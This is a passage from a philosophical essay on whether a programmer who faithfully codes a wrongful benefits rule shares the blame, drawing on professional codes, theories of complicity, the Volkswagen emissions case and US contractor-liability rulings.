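Three American-based organisations publish the codes most relevant to the benefits programmer. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in many fields, the IEEE began in electrical engineering and electronics, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers computing. The table compares the NSPE code as revised in 2019, the IEEE code of 2020 and the ACM code of 2018.

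| | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount | The same, and also protect privacy and strive for ethical design | Contribute to human well-being and make the public good the central concern |
| Harmful uses | Tell the employer or client, and any appropriate authority, if overruled where life or property is in danger; do not join in business with people believed to be dishonest | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public or the environment | Avoid harm, justify any harm that is intended, and report risks |
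| Leaving a project | Withdraw if a client insists on plans that break engineering standards | No specific rule | Let one's own ethical judgment be the final guide to whether to take on an assignment |

Many of these provisions concern safety, and a duty about safety is different from a duty about ends. An engineer who makes sure that a missile never explodes on the launch pad has protected the launch crew, but has not asked whether anyone should fire it at a city. Davis quotes Tom Lehrer's song about Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for Nazi Germany and later for the United States. In the song, von Braun says that where the rockets come down is not his department, which an engineer with an excellent safety record could also say.

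"Welfare" is the word in the NSPE and IEEE codes that could cover the ends a system serves. PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics Course* (2014), training material for engineers, says that almost all analysis of the commitment to welfare has dealt with immediate catastrophes, such as collapsing buildings, and has paid very little attention to welfare itself. A course vendor is not a strong authority, but the observation is consistent with the NSPE's rule on withdrawing from a project, which applies when plans break engineering standards. The benefits software may meet all of those standards. The NSPE's ban on joining with dishonest people fits this case better, if the programmer knows why the official wants the ten-day rule.

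The ACM's code deals with ends most directly. When harm is an intentional part of a system, the code provides that "those responsible are obligated to ensure that the harm is ethically justified". This applies to the benefits software, since the official intends the rule to stop payments, but "those responsible" leaves open whether the programmer is one of them. The code's provision on assignments is more useful because it gives computing professionals the final decision about whether to take part, which makes it hard to argue that the decision was somebody else's.

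Davis goes further than any of these codes. He holds that an engineer whose product fails to benefit humankind, however clever it is, has failed "as an engineer". By that standard, the ten-day software is bad engineering even if it never crashes. But this is Davis's view of what engineering is for, and many engineers who design weapons or slot machines would not think they had promised to meet that standard.

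A broad promise is also hard to apply. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that words like "fairness" and "dignity" have many conflicting meanings, and that developers have to interpret them as they see fit. "Welfare" is just as unclear, since one engineer may think it requires generous benefits and another low taxes. Where a code is vague, engineers therefore end up applying their private views in the profession's name, as Florman feared. The ten-day rule is easier to judge because withholding money from people who are legally owed it is wrong on either view of welfare.

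Leaving a project seldom breaks a professional duty. Whitbeck explains that doctors have a duty to stay with their patients because the relationship between doctor and patient is part of the treatment. Engineers mostly protect people they will never meet, so no general rule forbids them to leave before a replacement arrives, although leaving then would be wrong in some cases. Whitbeck also warns against treating moral problems as multiple-choice questions. The benefits programmer could offer a version that accepts any form posted within ten days before deciding whether to code the rule or resign.

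### Programmers who never promised

Most programmers hold no engineering licence and have never sworn to follow a code of ethics. The US council that writes the licensing exams introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. The ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals, including non-members, but an organisation cannot make promises for people who have not joined it.

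Davis mentions programmers who claim to be "artists rather than engineers". His account can still cover some of them, because signing a code is only one way to take on responsibility. A programmer who tells the agency that it can rely on their professional judgment has done roughly what the engineer under the guillotine did. The job title "software engineer" is weaker evidence that someone has taken on responsibility, since an employer may give them the title without asking what they think it involves.

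It is unclear who belongs to the profession of AI development. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) quotes Gasser and colleagues, who call the problem "a perfect definitional storm". AI teams often include members of other professions, with their own associations, and people who work outside any system of accreditation. A licensed engineer, a doctor and a self-taught programmer might therefore build a system together after making different professional promises, or none. It would be odd if only the engineer had to care whom the system harmed. Alpern's principle avoids this result because it bases each person's obligation on what they are able to do.

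Codes may also have little effect on people they do cover. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* reports that AI developers often do not follow the existing IEEE and ACM codes, and suggests that poor education and competitive pressure are among the reasons. People who break a promise have still made it, but if hardly anyone in a field treats its code as binding, the public has little reason to trust the people who work there. Davis argues that the profession gets this trust in return for its promise.

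### AI developers without a professional community

Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, argue that AI developers are moral agents who see themselves as responsible for more than their role. They draw on Applbaum's work on roles and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of moral agency. In their view, developers lack a strong community to which they can submit their choices for ethical scrutiny, and often work in places that make it hard to act on their judgment. Griffin and colleagues also criticise the excuses that go with the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people contribute to one outcome.

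For an earlier paper by the same authors, Tricia Griffin interviewed 40 developers between February and October 2022. Griffin searched LinkedIn for people working in artificial intelligence, machine learning or data science and checked their profiles to confirm that they built such systems. Other participants referred ten of the 40. The researchers aimed for a balance of gender, ethnicity, industry and geography.

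Griffin asked developers whether they could pause a project, or pull a module from use, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and 7 said they could not pause anything. The remaining 3 did not get the question. When she asked whether they ought to have this power, 16 said yes, but 18 thought they should only be able to raise the matter with someone else. So even some people who care about harm share Florman's reluctance to let individual developers decide.

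Seventeen participants described their occupation as neither ethical nor unethical. When Griffin asked what it aims at, as medicine aims at health, the most common answer was that it depends on the employer. Developers would aim at health in a hospital, justice in a law firm, and perhaps just accuracy at a weapons manufacturer. The paper calls such people "ethical chameleons". On Davis's view, a group that takes its purpose from each new employer has not yet promised the public anything about ends.

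Forty volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are among developers worldwide. People who agree to an interview about ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, as the authors acknowledge. Griffin also asked participants not to discuss specific projects, to protect them, so the answers record what people believed they could do, not whether anyone could still halt a project when facing a deadline. The answers also date from 2022, and the work has changed a great deal since.

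The lack of a professional community makes developers less blameworthy for some failures. A doctor who is unsure about a treatment can ask colleagues who share a standard, while a developer who has to trade fairness against safety may have nobody to ask. But this excuse is weaker for easy questions, such as whether to cheat claimants, which developers can answer without a professional association.

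Griffin would leave legal responsibility with the companies that deploy AI systems, or with their chief executives, but she expects developers to account for their choices. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she discusses the Dutch child benefit scandal, which brought down the government in 2021. She says that somebody set an algorithm's parameters so that it rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud, and that the public discussion never included the developers.

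## Complicity: contributing to another person's wrong

Engineers ought not to help other people do wrong, even if they have promised the public nothing. Someone who lends a burglar a crowbar, knowing what it is for, does something wrong even without breaking into the house. This is complicity, and it threatens premise 3 of the implementer's defence, that people answer only for ends they chose and features they decided. People blame the lender even though the lender did not choose the burglary or plan any part of it.

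In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book of the same name, Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong committed by someone else, called the principal. The contribution must be of a kind that causes or could cause the wrong.

Complicity differs from committing a wrong jointly. The gunman, the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery are all principals, and each is fully responsible for the robbery. An accomplice can help from outside, without the principal knowing. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward 2017) gives the example of a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees a robbery in progress and distracts a passing patrol car by pretending to need help. Anglo-American law treats her as an accomplice, although the robbers don't know about her.

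Vicarious responsibility requires no contribution. A commanding officer may have to answer for what a soldier did because of their relationship. Mere association also differs from complicity, since a colleague who eats lunch with the benefits official every day has not helped to stop any payments. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that only a contributing action makes someone an accomplice, and treats being tainted by another person's wrong separately.

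In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. Accomplices must contribute voluntarily, and they must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. They need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, although some courts require that too. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. In another of their examples, which is very close to the implementer's case, a scientist who does a technical job on a nuclear bomb, purely for pay and to someone else's specification, is complicit in making the bomb, as are the scientists who planned it.

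People who cross this threshold need to justify their contribution, and may be able to. In Lepora and Goodin's view, an aid worker who supplies a warlord because people will otherwise starve is complicit but may be doing the right thing on balance. Mellema holds that contributing as an accomplice is always blameworthy. The disagreement is partly about what "complicit" means, but Lepora and Goodin's usage is more helpful for engineers because it lets a programmer admit having helped with a wrong and still defend the decision.

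### Making a difference through someone else

The implementer's defence gets much of its appeal from the truism that people are responsible for their own actions, not other people's. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, accepts the truism but points out that a person's own actions include contributing to what others do. The programmer supplied the code the official uses to stop payments, and has to answer for supplying it. In Gardner's account, principals and accomplices both make a causal difference to the world, but accomplices do so by influencing what principals do.

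This explains how the official can be the only person who denied the claims while the programmer's responsibility remains an open question. Gardner's example is killing, which he defines roughly as causing a death other than by contributing to somebody else's killing. A man who hires a hitman causes the victim's death, but only the hitman kills. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food has killed the child, but a parent who fails to stop a poisoner has at most contributed to a killing by the poisoner. Torturing and enslaving work the same way, since nobody can do either by getting another person to do it.

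Denying a benefit claim is plausibly one of these acts, because it takes an official's authority. The programmer may therefore be telling the truth when telling a claimant that the official denied the claim, but an accomplice would say the same, so the statement doesn't rule out complicity.

Gardner argues that accomplices must actually contribute to the wrong. Suppose a burglar uses a neighbour's tools but would have got in without them. The number of burglaries is the same either way, but Gardner thinks the neighbour has still made a difference, because a burglary to which the neighbour contributed has replaced one to which the neighbour did not. The neighbour can offset one against the other only if they lent the tools in order to prevent the burglary that would otherwise have happened. If the burglar never uses the tools, the neighbour has only tried to help, which may be wrong but for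 Gardner isn't complicity.

### Doing one's part

In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) objects that a person can make a difference to a crime without contributing causally to it. If someone gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one, the murder is different from the one that would have happened, but the shirt did nothing to bring about the death. Gardner can reply that a shirt doesn't assist a murder, but he then needs to explain what counts as assisting when the outcome would have been the same without it.

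Kutz would rather give up the causal requirement. He discusses an 1894 Alabama case in which the brothers-in-law of a judge named Tally set out to kill a man named Ross. Somebody telegraphed a warning to Ross, and Tally wired the operator not to deliver it. The brothers-in-law killed Ross, and nobody could show that the warning would have saved him. The court thought Tally was guilty if he had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life". Kutz agrees that Tally was an accomplice, but denies that removing one possible escape is the same as causing a death.

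Kutz holds that people are complicit because of a participatory intention, an intention to do their part in something a group does together. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make". In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), Kutz applies this to the airmen who firebombed Dresden. So many planes took part that a single crew probably changed nothing, yet Kutz holds every participant accountable for the firestorm.

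Accountability of this kind need not mean guilt for homicide. The commentary *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* argues that nobody should accuse the individual airmen of homicide, but that they owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny. An airman who said he didn't care what happened because he had no effect on the number of deaths would be missing something.

Pauer-Studer reports two of Kutz's examples about technical staff. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a company that puts them into consumer products and, the engineer has reason to believe, into land mines. Kutz considers the engineer complicit because of their continual dealings with the company. In his view, the engineer is more complicit than a clerk who ships the mines and less complicit than the vice-president in charge of selling them. In the second, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory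 on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project, so her intentions must include that project.

This stretches the idea of intention a long way, since Miriam may intend only to publish papers and pay her rent. Lepora and Goodin criticise Kutz for failing to distinguish participating in a project, which people do from the inside, from contributing to it, which they can do from the outside. If they are right, Miriam can be complicit without having a military purpose, because it is enough that she knows what her research is for and supplies it.

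### When no single contribution is needed

Bazargan-Forward's "Assassination Fund" tests both views. A villain asks other criminals for money to hire a hitman to kill a troublesome politician. Hundreds of small donations arrive, totaling far more than the hitman's fee, and the villain hires him. If any one donor had given nothing, the politician would still have died.

Kutz can say that every donor is complicit, because each gave money as their part of a common plan. Gardner's answer seems to depend on what happened to the money. A donation that went to the hitman helped to pay for the killing, even though the villain had plenty more, while one that stayed at the bottom of the barrel helped nobody. It is hard to accept that if two criminals each sent $100 in the same hope, only one could be an accomplice, depending on which notes the villain happened to pick up.

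But a causal account handles the fund better than Bazargan-Forward allows. On one standard theory, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the hitman charges $10,000 and 150 people give $100 each. Any 100 of those donations would be exactly enough to hire him, so every donation is a necessary part of some sufficient set. Bazargan-Forward denies this, but that seems right only if the set has to include all 150 donations. The theory is less helpful with the unspent notes, which played no part in paying the hitman.

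Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what people could expect when they made it, so a donor's complicity does not depend on which notes the villain happened to use. Donors who give early do not know how much others will give, so their money might turn out to be needed. Lepora and Goodin call such contributions "potentially essential". A back-up assassin's contribution is also potentially essential, because the first assassin's gun might jam. This seems the best way to keep complicity connected to causation, but it would probably excuse a donor who could see that the fund was already full. Kutz would still call that donor complicit. Bazargan-Forward would too, on the different ground that donors who accept the villain's promise make the villain their agent.

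### Complicity as ordinary causation

Where a contribution does make a difference, Bazargan-Forward thinks that complicity often adds nothing to ordinary responsibility for causing harm. In Bazargan-Forward's case "Uncertain Murder 1", someone who wants an innocent enemy dead asks a friend to kill him, putting the chance that the friend will do it at 60 percent, and the friend does it. In "Uncertain Murder 2", the same person builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time, and it works. Bazargan-Forward holds that the person is responsible on the same basis in both cases, having culpably caused a death, even though the first death came about through someone else's free action.

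Blomberg (2023) argues similarly in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*. In the paper's example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He can shoot Mouzone himself or truthfully tell Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Each option has an 80 percent chance of getting Mouzone killed. Blomberg thinks Stringer is fully to blame for the killing either way. If Omar does the shooting, he is presumably fully to blame too, so one person's blame need not reduce another's.

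Gardner would point out that the person in "Uncertain Murder 1" has not killed anyone. Bazargan-Forward replies that this is a fact about words. Someone who pays another person to lie has not told a lie, but what they have done is morally much the same. That seems right about how much blame they deserve. But Gardner's distinction still affects what each person must explain, since the friend must explain the killing and the person who asked for it must explain the request.

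Both pairs fit the official better than the programmer. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, much as the official wants the claims to fail, whereas the programmer may dislike the ten-day rule. Blomberg focuses on people who intend the other person's act, but adds that someone who brings it about recklessly or negligently can plausibly be responsible too, though less than fully to blame.

Suppose one version of the benefits software starts closing claims on a fixed date, while another waits for the official to press a button, which the programmer thinks is 60 percent likely. If someone else's free decision along the way doesn't change the basis of responsibility, the programmer who wrote the second version can't avoid blame merely by pointing out that the official pressed the button.

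### Putting numbers on blame

Accomplices can be slightly or seriously to blame. Lepora and Goodin make the amount depend on four factors: how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how large the contribution is or might be, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an essay that applies their scheme to technology, gives the formula:

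blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A contributor's responsibility depends on how voluntarily they acted, how much they knew about their contribution, and how much they knew about the principal's wrong. If any of these three is entirely missing, the contributor bears no responsibility and so no blame. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint is therefore complicit but blameless.

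The contribution factor includes how causally close the help was to the wrong, whether its effects are reversible, and whether the accomplice helped make the plan. It also includes "centrality", which Lepora and Goodin define as the share of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. If there is a 0.7 probability that the agency would apply the ten-day rule through this programmer's code and a 0.3 probability that clerks would apply it by hand, the centrality of the code is 0.7.

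The programmer had no part in the planning, and the official can withdraw the rule at any time, so someone might put the overall contribution at only 0.3. Let responsibility be 0.6, because the programmer suspects what the rule is for but is under some pressure to write it. Let badness be 0.8, because withholding money from people who need it and are owed it is a serious wrong. If the programmer does not share the official's purpose at all, the result is:

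0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.144

Now suppose the programmer would get a bonus if the agency saved money, and so comes to share the official's purpose slightly, at 0.2. The formula adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which brings the total to 0.264.

Neither figure is a percentage of the blame, and the programmer's score and the official's need not add up to 1. Nobody can measure the badness of an unpaid benefit to one decimal place, and because the formula multiplies its inputs, small disagreements about them can change the score a lot. If reasonable people put responsibility between 0.5 and 0.7, badness between 0.7 and 0.9, and contribution between 0.2 and 0.5, the programmer who shares no purpose scores anywhere from 0.07 to 0.315. The formula is more useful for showing which facts raise or lower blame. For instance, if the programmer's suspicion about the rule turns into knowledge, blame goes up whatever the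 other numbers are.

The formula also links blame to the wrong itself, not to how blameworthy the principal is. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Sam is more to blame, even though Jim does the worse thing. Similarly, if someone had deceived the official about how late the forms arrive, a programmer who knew the truth could be more to blame than the official.

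Taken literally, the formula gives some strange results because its term for shared purpose leaves out badness. Suppose every factor runs from 0 to 1. An accomplice to illegal parking scores 1.01 if badness is 0.01 and every other factor is 1. A fully responsible and indispensable accomplice to a massacre who does not share its purpose scores only 1. To avoid this ranking, the scale for shared purpose would have to reflect how bad the purpose is.

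Peter French and Steven Ratner published comments on the book, and Lepora and Goodin (2016) replied. The book has prompted the worry that complicity can become a way to hold one person accountable for another's actions and all their consequences. This worry applies to the formula because it multiplies the programmer's responsibility by the badness of the official's wrong. If the official later cuts the deadline to five days, the wrong gets worse and the programmer's score seems to rise, although the programmer has done nothing more. Lepora and Goodin have a fair answer, since they judge contributions by what the contributor could and should have expected at the time. A programmer who had no reason to expect the shorter deadline would not be to blame for it.

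A single score also leaves out what a person is to blame for. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of someone's blame from its degree. A score of 0.144 would not separate a programmer who is slightly to blame for every claim that the software wrongly closes from one who is greatly to blame for a few of them.

### Complicity through a professional role

Pauer-Studer doubts that intentions are a reliable guide to complicity inside organisations, since people accused of complicity tend to describe their intentions favourably. She asks instead whether their description of their professional role is coherent. A basketball player can break a rule, but can't reject the rules altogether and still be a basketball player. Professions also have standards that define success, such as justice for a judge. If a role requires such a standard and the organisation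 makes it impossible to meet, people who work there can't coherently claim to hold that role, so they can't use the claim to escape a charge of complicity.

She applies this to Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's own courts. Morgen prosecuted SS officers for corruption and arrested the Gestapo chief at Auschwitz for 2,000 killings committed without official orders. He persuaded a court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. He took considerable risks, and the evidence of mass extermination deeply shocked him. After the war, he told an American interrogator that he had investigated war crimes, just as the Americans were doing.

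Pauer-Studer argues that Kutz's account does not fit Morgen, an SS judge who had no intention of taking part in the organization's notorious crimes. But Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, was the highest authority over its courts, and he allowed Morgen's most prominent trial to deter camp commandants from corruption. Justice was not available as a standard in those courts. Morgen was therefore wrong to think of himself as an ordinary judge, and by doing his job he confirmed the standards of the SS. Pauer-Studer similarly argues that Miriam cannot call herself simply a researcher when the project aims to produce weapons.

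Pauer-Studer accepts that some people who work in a harmful organisation are not complicit, because they stay to subvert it. Her test works best against people who flatter themselves, but a programmer who says "I write whatever I'm paid to write" is describing the job coherently. Pauer-Studer could answer that this programmer still confirms the organisation's standards by doing the work. But if that is enough for complicity, Morgen's incoherence was not what made him complicit.

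### The faithful programmer

Suppose the benefits programmer knows that the ten-day rule will stop payments people are legally owed, codes it as specified, and hands over the software, which the agency uses. On Gardner's account, the programmer is an accomplice unless they had a justification for helping, because the official stopped the payments with the programmer's code. Kutz would reach the same verdict because the programmer intended to do their part in the agency's project. The two accounts would differ if the agency had ordered the same software from two teams and used only the other team's version. Gardner would say this programmer had merely tried to help, while Kutz could still call them complicit.

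Bazargan-Forward would treat the programmer whose code the agency used as having helped cause the harm, and would ask how culpable they were. For Lepora and Goodin, the programmer is complicit even without sharing the official's purpose, and the programmer's blame depends largely on how free they were to refuse. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* suggests a harsher possibility, that the programmer was a joint principal in the wrong. It classes a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to later harms, but it classes consultants as joint principals if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The benefits programmer also built something for one particular wrong, but may differ from the consultants in having merely accepted the official's plan without adopting it.

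Pauer-Studer's account gives the weakest case against the programmer. An agency that pays most claims correctly is very different from the SS, so its employees can usually describe themselves as public servants without contradiction. Someone coding the ten-day rule can't, and employees in general couldn't if denying lawful claims became the agency's main business.

None of these accounts requires the programmer to have chosen the end or decided any feature of the software, so if any of them is correct, premise 3 is false. The programmer may still have been ignorant or under pressure, but those are excuses for having helped, and the implementer's defence was meant to show that the programmer needs no excuse.

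## Authorship: when the implementer also decides

An accomplice is responsible for helping with someone else's decision, but programmers also make their own decisions as they work. If the official's staff left something open and the programmer decided it, the programmer is the author of that feature. Premise 2, that the implementer only made the design work, is therefore false for that feature.

An author has more to justify than an accomplice. If a claimant asks why the deadline is ten days, the programmer can at least point to the official, who has to justify the number. But if the programmer chose to start the ten days before the letter was sent, the programmer alone has to justify that choice.

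### Choices the specification leaves open

"Within ten days" is less precise than it looks, which becomes clear when someone has to code it. The specification for the benefits software contains the deadline and the text of the letters, but it could easily lack every item marked "nothing" below.

| Feature | In the specification | In the code | Programmer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the deadline | Ten days | Claims close after ten days | Accomplice |
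| Letters | Full text | The software prints the text | Accomplice |
| Start of the ten days | Nothing | The clock starts when the software creates the letter, three days before the agency posts it | Author of the lost days |
| Matching threshold | Match forms to claims | The software ignores a form unless the name on it is a 95 percent match, so a misspelt name counts as no form | Author of the threshold |
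| Default for a missing date | Nothing | An undated form counts as late | Author of the default |
| Error handling | Nothing | If the scanner fails overnight, the software finds no forms and closes every claim due that day | Author of those closures |
| Appeals | Claimants may appeal online | Only people with an open claim can log in | Author of the obstacle |
| Logging | Nothing | The software keeps no record of when a form arrived | Author of the missing evidence |

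The programmer also picks variable names and a database, but those choices don't affect claimants. The programmer is the author of a harm when it results from a choice that the specification left open, that affects how claimants are treated, and that nobody in charge of the policy made.

Suppose the agency sends 10,000 letters in a month. Of the forms that come back, 600 arrive more than ten days after the letters were posted, and another 900 arrive between seven and ten days after. If the ten days are counted from posting, the rule closes 600 of these claims. If they are counted from three days earlier, claimants have only seven days after posting, and the rule closes 1,500. The programmer helped the official close 600 claims and made the decision that closed the other 900. The official still shares the blame for those 900, for imposing the deadline without paying attention to when it began.

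Programmers settle many of these points without noticing. Many servers run on Coordinated Universal Time, so in winter their day ends at 7 p.m. Michigan time, and an online form sent at 7:30 p.m. on the last day is late. A programmer who never thought about time zones can hardly be said to have decided this, but nobody else did either, and the programmer was best placed to see that there was a decision to make. How much blame they deserve depends on whether a careful programmer would have noticed.

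The programmer can return a choice to the official by asking about it. If the official replies that the clock should start when the software creates the letter, the decision is the official's, and the programmer who codes it is an accomplice again. This works only if the official understands the question. If the programmer writes "OK to use system date?", the official will probably say yes without knowing that claimants will lose three days, in which case the programmer has still made the decision, even with the official's approval.

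The programmer can also fill gaps in the specification in ways that help claimants. Without departing from it, the programmer could start the clock at posting, halt the nightly run when the scanner returns nothing, and log every form that arrives. The official might be annoyed, but would find it hard to object publicly to people getting the full ten days. Secretly changing the ten days to thirty would deceive the agency about what its software does. That might be justified when the rule is unlawful, but it needs a defence that filling a gap generously doesn't.

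### Volkswagen's engineers

Some commissioners ask for a result and leave the means to the engineers. In 2006 James Liang, who worked in Volkswagen's diesel development department in Germany, began designing a new engine for the American market with his colleagues. According to the US Justice Department's announcement of his guilty plea, they realised they could not design one that met the stricter American emissions standards, so they wrote software that detected official tests and made the car pass them while polluting more on the road. Liang moved to the United States in 2008 to help launch the cars and attended meetings at which colleagues told regulators that the cars met the standards.

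In September 2016 Liang pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. A federal judge in Detroit sentenced him in August 2017 to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine.

It is lawful to want a diesel car that sells well in America and passes its emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers supplied the deception, so they could not have said that they only made someone else's design work. Managers who set a target that honest engineering can't reach are also to blame if they know this or deliberately avoid finding out. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, some engineers objected to the software in 2006 and took the matter to a supervisor, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. That made the supervisor an author of the fraud too, but the engineers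 were still responsible for inventing it.

Liang's prison sentence doesn't show how much of the plan he devised, because people can join a conspiracy without devising any of it. A programmer who had typed in a colleague's test-detection routine, knowing what it was for, could have faced the same charge. If the official had asked only for software that cut spending by 8 percent, and the benefits programmer had come up with the ten-day rule, the programmer would be in the same position as the engineers who devised the routine.

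### Whether a specification can be complete

A complete specification would have to state unambiguously what the software does with every possible input. Such a document would already be a program, and whoever wrote it would have done the programming. Agencies hire programmers because their own staff don't write such documents, so it seems that every implementer decides at least part of what the software does.

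That is true, but the defence only needs the specification to be complete about the points that affect people. The official's staff could specify the start of the clock, the matching threshold and everything else in the table, and leave the programmer to choose only details such as variable names. They could not foresee every case, since many appear only when someone writes or tests the code, but the programmer can ask the official to decide each one as it arises. Premise 2 can therefore be true, or nearly true, of a programmer who keeps asking, but it is false of one who built a working system from four pages of requirements without asking.

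### When the customer is the author of a design

American courts have had to decide when a design belongs to the customer who approved it. In April 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, partly over the escape hatch. It opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

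In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), a majority of five to four held that state law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

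The Court explained that approval and conformity together ensure that a government officer, and not merely the contractor, considered the feature in dispute. On this view, a feature belongs to whoever considered and accepted it, even if an engineer thought of it. The ten-day deadline would pass this test, since the official's staff put it in the specification and the code conforms to it. The choice of when the clock starts would fail, because nobody at the agency considered it.

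The Court required a warning because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to hide risks, since they might lose the contract by disclosing them and would face no penalty for keeping quiet. The requirement also makes moral sense, because someone who doesn't know about a danger can't have decided to accept it. If the programmer knew that forms take twelve days to come back and the official did not, the official would not have decided to accept the lost payments by signing. In the original example the official already knows this, so a warning would change nothing. The programmer would have met all three conditions for the deadline and still have helped to cheat people.

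Two examples in the opinion show the limits of a customer's authorship. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the maker to include a safety feature, because the maker can satisfy both the law and the contract. If a procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards, the government has no significant interest in that feature. An agency that buys a ready-made claims system containing a ten-day rule resembles that officer. The vendor's employees wrote the rule, although the agency is responsible for using it.

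Boyle's father had urged a different test, which another appeals court had adopted. It would have protected contractors who took little or no part in the design, and also those who warned the government of the risks, told it about alternative designs and received clear authorisation to proceed. This test is closer to the moral question, because it depends on what the contractor contributed. The U.S. Supreme Court preferred its own conditions because it wanted to stop juries from second-guessing the government's choice of military equipment, and expected suppliers to pass the cost of any damages on to the government. Neither concern is a reason to think that an engineer who proposes a dangerous hatch is blameless. The Court did not settle whether Sikorsky had met the conditions, and sent the case back because a jury might have to decide that.

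The protection is also narrow. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a soldier sued the military contractor Fluor over a suicide bombing by an Afghan worker at an American base in Afghanistan. The army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but also to escort this worker around the base. Army investigators found that Fluor had let him walk around alone and check out tools that he used to make the bomb. The Court ruled six to three that federal law did not block the suit. It said that *Boyle* protects a contractor only where the suit challenges "a decision of the Government that the contractor merely carried out". This is nearly a legal version of the implementer's defence, and it does not cover what contractors do on their own initiative.

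Permission may not relieve the implementer of responsibility either. GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, argued that the immigration agency had authorised the policies over which detainees were suing it. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, the trial court denied the company immunity, reasoning that the agency had neither directed nor required those policies. A programmer whose manager says "do it however you like" has the same kind of permission and remains the author of whatever they do.

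### Coding a wrongful rule faithfully

Someone who carries out a government decision exactly may still be liable if the government had no authority to make it. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled the case of Captain Little, a naval commander who seized a Danish ship on the orders of the Secretary of the Navy. The orders exceeded the President's powers under the statute, and in 1804 the Court held Little liable to the ship's owner, even though he had acted "with pure intention". The benefits official also has no authority to deny lawful claims, so if the same reasoning applied, the official's order would not protect the programmer from liability.

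Having to pay for a ship doesn't make a person blameworthy, and Little may have deserved sympathy. But he did seize the ship himself. It is harder to say whether the programmer has committed a wrong of their own or only helped with the official's.

Without the software, clerks would close the late claims by hand. A clerk who knowingly refuses people money they are owed wrongs them directly, even if someone else wrote the rule, just as an executioner kills a prisoner whom a judge sentenced. The programmer's code does the clerks' work for thousands of claimants, with no clerk in a position to object. The programmer therefore seems at least as directly involved in the wrong as the clerks would be.

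The programmer can reply that nothing happens until the agency runs the software, and that the agency is free to scrap it. This makes the programmer less like the clerk and more like a forger who makes a false passport to a customer's design. The customer deceives the border guard, but the forger has already done wrong by making the passport. Similarly, a programmer who knowingly builds software for withholding people's money has done wrong by building it, and has to answer for that even if the agency cancels the project the day before launch. In that case the programmer is not an accomplice on Gardner's account, because there was no wrong by the agency to contribute to.

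The comparison is weak in one respect. A false passport is false wherever it goes, while a ten-day deadline is harmful only because the post is slow and the forms come back late. Coding the rule is therefore the programmer's own wrong only if they know, or ought to know, what it will do in this agency. If they do, the forger seems the right comparison, and even a complete specification would not remove every kind of authorship, because the programmer would still have decided to make the system, even if they decided none of its features.

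### Deliberators and executors

Bazargan-Forward offers another way to connect the person who carries out a plan to the plan's purpose. Usually the same person weighs the reasons for an action and performs it, but two people can split this work. In his 2022 book *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability*, he calls the person who supplies the reasons the "deliberator" and the person who acts on them the "executor". His *Individual Accountability for Cooperatively Committed Wrongs* observes that people routinely divide agency like this, through promises, requests, demands and shared action. The official and the programmer divide it this way too, so his theory starts from the same division of labour as the implementer's defence.

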